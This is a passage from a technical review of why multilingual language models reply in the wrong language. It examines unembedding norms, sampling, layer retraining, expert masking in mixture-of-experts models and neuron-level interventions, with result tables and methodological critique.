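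The wrong language can be the language of the prompt or whichever language dominates the model, so it is not always English. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 replies in French to a French prompt that requests German. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after researchers trained Qwen2 to forget certain content in English, it answered mostly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The same training did not cause language confusion in Llama 2.

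Part of the default may be built into the unembedding matrix. A token's score is

$$s_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert\,\lVert e_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $e_i$ is the token's vector and $\theta_i$ its angle to the hidden state. A token with a longer vector can win even if it points in a slightly worse direction. Zhang and colleagues found that 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens in Qwen3 8B are among the longest 5% of vectors, along with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens but only 0.14% of tokens in other scripts. In one example, dividing each score by the vector's length removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. This cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, as the researchers point out, because both have many long vectors.

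#### An unlucky draw

On the sampling account, the model gives the right language a higher probability, but the software occasionally picks a less probable token and the model continues from there. The Command R reply with "called" is a clear example. The high entropy at the points where Command R switches language and the effect of temperature on single words also support this account.

In Qwen3 8B, random sampling seems to explain little of the switching into the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues examined positions where the candidates for sampling included a token in a different language from the preceding one. That token was the most probable candidate 56.7% of the time, so always picking the most probable token lowered the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

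However, a token in the right language ranked among the top three in 99.3% of cases. Zhang and colleagues used this to train a small network that reads the final hidden state and blocks tokens from unsuitable scripts. The network reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. The final hidden state evidently still contains enough information to identify the right script.

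#### How the explanations fit together

The three explanations are compatible because they describe different steps. A weak signal or a strong default narrows or reverses the gap between the scores $s_r$ and $s_w$. This shows in the last layers, which turn the state into words. Harrasse and colleagues found that late language features draw directly on early ones, so a failure that becomes visible late may have started much earlier. If the gap is narrow, sampling can pick either language, and if the wrong language is clearly ahead, the model picks it at any temperature. Either way, the chosen token becomes part of the text and makes the next tokens more likely to be in the same language.

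The main cause probably depends on the kind of error. Stray words in Command R look like sampling accidents. A strong default to English explains Llama 3's whole replies in English much better, because tuning greatly changes how often they occur and the wrong language often returns after researchers correct the first token. The stray characters in Qwen3 8B fall in between, since the two languages have similar probabilities and the wrong one is slightly more often the likelier of the two.

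Activation patching could show where the failure begins when a model writes its whole reply in the wrong language. Researchers would take a Chinese question that Llama 3 answers in English and replace the hidden state at its last token, one layer at a time, with the one from a different question that the model answers in Chinese. If a patch in the middle layers made the model answer in Chinese, that would show the last layers can convert the answer into Chinese, and the fault would lie in the signal they receive without the patch. If only patches in the last few layers worked, the conversion itself would more likely be the cause.

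## Disabling or retraining chosen layers

Patching changes a model's hidden states without changing its layers. Researchers can also retrain or damage the layers themselves. If certain layers control the output language, changing only those layers should affect the language of a reply more than its content.

### Two ways to fail

*LinguaMap* tests Qwen3 32B and BLOOM 7.1B and separates two kinds of failure. A model may reply in the right language but get a question wrong that it can probably solve in English, or it may give the right answer in the wrong language. The researchers therefore score whether the answer is correct in any language separately from language consistency, which is the share of replies mainly in the intended language.

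One of the tests is MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. The instruction is either in the language of the question or in English, but it always tells the model to reason in the language of the question. The table shows Qwen's results in percent.

| Language of the question | Instruction in that language: consistency / accuracy | Instruction in English: consistency / accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
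| Spanish | 0.3 / 76.3 | 0.3 / 76.0 |
| French | 0.9 / 72.9 | 1.1 / 72.7 |
| Japanese | 52.3 / 43.7 | 25.0 / 60.9 |
| Hindi | 69.1 / 34.2 | 14.1 / 49.4 |
| Arabic | 48.4 / 6.4 | 1.3 / 43.6 |

In Spanish and French, Qwen almost never stayed in the language of the question, but it answered about three quarters of the questions correctly. In Arabic, the problem was accuracy, which was 6.4% with an Arabic instruction and 77.1% when everything was in English. An English instruction raised accuracy to 43.6% but made Qwen abandon Arabic almost completely. This fits Punglia and colleagues' finding that models do better when they can work in English. However, 6.4% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the Arabic replies probably contained no usable answer.

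BLOOM responded in the right language more often than Qwen (68% compared with 45% on average, including English) but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was only 21% in English, so the low score is not due to a failure to carry knowledge from one language to another.

### Retraining the last layers

To choose which layers to retrain, the researchers applied the logit lens at every position of the replies, joined the tokens into words and classified each word's language. In Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, English dominated until layer 55, a relative depth of 0.86. After that, the language of the question became more common when the instruction was in the same language, but not when the instruction was in English. BLOOM had no English stage. Its probability of English stayed below 0.1, while the probability of the question's language was low in the middle layers and recovered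 after layer 20 of 30.

The researchers trained on 2,500 business questions from MMLU in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, setting aside a fifth for validation. The instructions were in English and the worked reasoning was in the language of the question. They retrained only BLOOM's last layer and Qwen's last two or three (the paper gives both numbers). They report retraining 3 to 5% of the parameters, but by their own parameter counts the share is about 5% for Qwen (1.5 of 32 billion) and 7% for BLOOM (0.5 of 7.1 billion).

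For comparison, they also retrained all layers and, in separate runs, a random selection of layers. The table shows Qwen's language consistency and task score as percentages. The MMLU questions are from subjects outside business, and the XQuAD questions have answers in a given passage.

| Test | Before | All layers | Last layers | Random layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, English instruction | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 98.3 / 1.7 |
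| MGSM, English instruction | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 53.8 / 0.0 |
| XQuAD, English instruction | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 | 97.9 / 1.1 |
| MGSM, one language throughout | 65.6 / 66.6 | 99.5 / 90.5 | 99.2 / 86.8 | 65.9 / 0.1 |
| XQuAD, one language throughout | 81.1 / 55.5 | 100 / 57.6 | 99.8 / 55.9 | 47.4 / 0.4 |

Retraining the last layers corrected the language about as well as retraining the whole model did, with a loss of two to four points of accuracy on MMLU and MGSM. In BLOOM, it raised consistency on MMLU from 29.5% to 98.7%, while accuracy stayed near 22%.

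The lightest retraining, a single pass through the data that updated only Qwen's last layer, came closest to changing the output language alone. Average consistency on a sample of MMLU questions rose from 24.5% to 99.7%, while average accuracy rose only from 65.4% to 66.7%. Accuracy changed much more in some languages, falling from 49.0% to 23.1% in Hindi and rising from 49.0% to 66.4% in Arabic.

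With more training, the last layers clearly affected more than the output language. Qwen's accuracy on English mathematics questions rose from 66.0% to 95.6%, although it had already answered all of them in English. The training examples may have taught the model how to set out its reasoning and final answer, so the gains in other languages may also have come from this rather than from using the right language.

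The random layers are a poor control, because retraining them destroyed the model's ability to answer. *LinguaMap* takes this as evidence that the choice of layers matters. But training was unstable even in the last layers. Retraining the last four layers for four passes reduced Qwen's average accuracy to 4.8%, while retraining the last five for four passes gave 73.9%. Unstable training, rather than the choice of layers, could therefore explain the collapse with random layers. And on two of the tests, the model with retrained random layers still wrote in the right language about 98% of the time, so the last layers may not be the only ones where training can fix the output language.

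The researchers also checked that retraining had not changed the middle layers. Hidden states there were as similar across translations of a prompt as they had been before retraining, necessarily so because the layers up to that point were frozen.

### A repair does not locate the choice

The successful repair shows that the last layers are enough to correct the language. The hidden states that reach them must still contain the answer's content in a usable form. Information about the intended language must also be available, either at the current position or at earlier positions that the last layers can read through attention. The repair does not show that the original model chose the wrong language in those layers.

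Suppose a 32-layer model is given an Arabic question and selects English as the output language at layer 16, and the later layers normally preserve that selection. A researcher retrains only layer 32 on Arabic answers. The attention heads in that layer can detect that the question is in Arabic, and training teaches the layer to override the signal for English. The model then replies in Arabic, although layer 16 still selects English. Retraining layer 16 might have worked just as well.

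Retraining can create a mechanism that the original model did not have, whereas a patch tests only the existing layers. Researchers could learn more from retraining by applying it to blocks of equal size at several depths, with training stable enough to preserve accuracy. If early, middle and late blocks all corrected the output language, success with the last layers would not show where the fault began. If only late blocks worked, that would show where the fault is easiest to correct, but it could arise in an earlier layer.

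Damaging a layer tests whether the model needs that layer to write in a given language. If damaging a late layer changes the output language, that does not show which layers set the language. The same limit applies to Srivastav's removal of the language axis at the last layer. Damage to the components that produce French words could force the model into another language even if much earlier layers had set the output language to French.

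### Masking a language's experts

Some models make it easy to disable small parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer replaces its single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. A component called the router gives every expert a score based on the token's hidden state $h$. If $S(h)$ is the set of the $K$ experts with the highest scores, the layer's expert output is

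$$\sum_{i \in S(h)} \alpha_i(h)\, f_i(h)$$

where $f_i$ is expert $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight, which comes from applying the softmax function to the selected scores.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that serve mainly one language in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model. They ran Belebele's reading passages through the model in ten languages and recorded how often the router chose each expert. For every layer and language, they took the 15 most frequently chosen experts. If $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the share of tokens in language $\ell$ that the router sends to expert $i$, they called the expert exclusive to that language when

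$$\frac{p_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell'} p_i^{(\ell')}} > 0.4$$

An expert that the router uses equally for all ten languages scores 0.1. The term "exclusive" is too strong, since other languages can account for more than half of the total.

Language-exclusive experts are more common in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. The router also sends different languages to more similar sets of experts in the middle layers. German, Spanish, French and other languages with plenty of training data have very few exclusive experts.

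To disable an expert, Chen and colleagues set its router score to −10⁹, so that the router picks the next best one instead. They did this in the first five layers (0–4), five middle layers (22–26) or the last five (43–47). The table shows the results on MGSM when they disabled each language's own experts. An answer counts as accurate if the number is correct, whatever language the answer is in.

| Language | Accuracy, %: no mask / early / middle / late | Replies in the right language, %: no mask / early / late |
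| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 84.8 / 53.6 / 84.0 / 72.4 | 97.6 / 99.2 / 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 / 6.8 / 48.0 / 20.4 | 90.8 / 95.6 / 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 / 85.6 / 90.0 / 90.4 | 86.0 / 86.8 / 12.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 / 82.8 / 86.0 / 82.8 | 74.8 / 75.2 / 50.8 |
| Spanish | 92.8 / 92.4 / 92.8 / 91.2 | 95.6 / 96.0 / 90.4 |
| French | 86.4 / 87.2 / 86.4 / 88.0 | 88.0 / 89.6 / 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 / 84.4 / 90.0 / 87.6 | 95.2 / 94.4 / 89.2 |
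| English | 92.8 / 92.0 / 92.0 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 99.2 / 98.8 |

A more detailed table in the paper's appendix gives higher accuracy after late masking for Bengali (76.4%) and Swahili (30.4%), but the decline is clear either way. Changes of one or two points in the other languages are only a few of the 250 questions.

The French results are the best evidence that content and output language can be separated. After masking in the late layers, only 3.6% of the replies were in French, but accuracy did not fall. In Swahili, masking in the early layers made the model misread the questions, and accuracy collapsed even though the replies stayed in Swahili. General damage to the model could not easily explain both results.

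However, the late experts control more than the output language. In Swahili, masking them cut accuracy by more than half but barely changed the output language. Perhaps the model still wrote Swahili but reasoned badly in it, whereas it solved the French questions by switching to a language it handles well.

Late masking also disrupted translation. The share of outputs in the right language fell from 90.8% to 13.1% for French and from 95.7% to 21.3% for German. This share fell even when the model only had to reproduce text in the same language. English was again unaffected, which fits the idea that it is the default.

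Masking another language's experts usually made little difference, so the effect depends on which experts the researchers disable. But masking the late German experts reduced the share of Chinese questions answered in Chinese from 95.2% to 68.4%, and masking the early Swahili experts reduced Bengali accuracy from 84.8% to 72.8%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work independently of language. Masking had almost no effect there, but this is weak support because those layers contain few exclusive experts, so the mask removed less. Masking the same number of experts at each depth would be a fairer comparison.

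In layers 10 to 39, they also steered the router towards experts that English uses but does not dominate. On a set of mathematics problems, average accuracy over six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, and accuracy in Swahili rose from 52.8% to 60.0%. Steering the early or late layers lowered the average by about one percentage point. This fits the view that languages share much of their problem solving in the middle layers. However, the researchers report results for the steering strength that worked best, so the gain is probably a little too high.

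The late masking results show that the model needs certain experts to write reliably in French or German, but not that these experts determine the output language. The router selects an expert based on the hidden state entering the layer, so it can send French text to French experts only if that state already differs from the states for other languages. The experts may then strengthen a language selection made in earlier layers, or just supply the French words.

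### Switching neurons on and off

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, intervened on individual neurons in models without experts. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, but also examined Mistral Nemo 12B and two Aya Expanse models. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in each of 21 languages and computed the entropy of these frequencies, much as Harrasse and colleagues did for features. They kept the neurons most specific to one or a few languages.

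These neurons lie mainly in layers 17 to 28 of Llama's 32 layers. At the strictest threshold, Tibetan had 1,492 of them, Chinese 681, French 269 and English 61. Related languages share many of these neurons, with 290 common to Swedish and Danish.

#### What the layers show

Gurgurov and colleagues also used the logit lens and the fastText classifier to identify the output language at every layer. In Llama and Mistral Nemo, English appeared early and persisted, while the intended language emerged mainly in layers 25 to 30. In the Aya models, the intended language was weakly present throughout and peaked near the end.

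The researchers infer from the Llama and Mistral readings that these models select a language in the final layers, partly because the classifier's uncertainty about the language rises from about layer 20. But selecting a language should reduce uncertainty. In Aya, uncertainty does fall towards the end, and the researchers also take this as a sign of late selection. If opposite trends support the same conclusion, the measure is weak evidence of when selection happens. Low uncertainty in Llama's early layers could also mean that the classifier confidently labels meaningless fragments as English. The readings come from only six questions and show where the language becomes readable, not where the model selects it.

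#### Forcing a language

The causal test used the same six questions, such as "What is your name?", translated into all 21 languages. To make Llama answer a French question in Korean, the researchers set the French neurons to zero and added to each Korean neuron its average activation on Korean text:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's current activation and $b_i$ is the average. They compared this with replacing the activation with the average, and with adding a steering vector that contrasts the new language with the other 20. The table shows how often the reply was in the new language when they used the largest set of neurons.

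| Method | New language switched on, % | Old language switched off as well, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the average activation | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Replacing the activation | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Steering vector | 37.5 | 51.2 |

Switching off the old language helped with every method, so the two languages seem to compete. Success rates were higher for languages with plenty of training data, such as Chinese and German.

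The published examples show that the model still understood the questions. When asked in Russian where it was from and forced to answer in German, it said it came from Germany. When asked its name in French and forced to answer in Korean, it gave a Korean name. The forced language may have influenced the content of these replies as well as their wording. The researchers scored only the language, so the success rates don't measure whether the answer stayed the same.

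Adding a language's neurons had modest or neutral effects on most other tasks, including translation and reading comprehension. Activating the neurons of the task's language usually helped, and activating those of a related language often did too. Hindi and Urdu improved with almost any language's neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this to neurons with several functions, but it needs a different explanation. On XNLI, Llama's accuracy in Urdu started at 13%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. Llama must often have failed to name a valid option, so any change that made it name one could have raised the score.

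#### Falling back to another language

Finally, Gurgurov and colleagues put 70 English questions to Llama while disabling the neurons of more and more languages. When they disabled the English neurons, a few replies switched to Spanish, French or Russian. Once they had disabled the French neurons as well, the replies that switched were mostly in Russian. As they then disabled those for Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, German, Russian and Arabic, replies appeared in Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. They interpret this as a ranking of fallback languages inside the model.

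But setting the neurons to zero was not enough to produce this sequence. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, which subtracts a neuron's contribution instead of omitting it. The sequence therefore shows where the model goes when pushed away from a language, which may differ from where it would go if that language's signal were merely absent. The failure at zero also suggests that the few English-specific neurons are not required for writing English. Masking the English experts similarly left English output intact.
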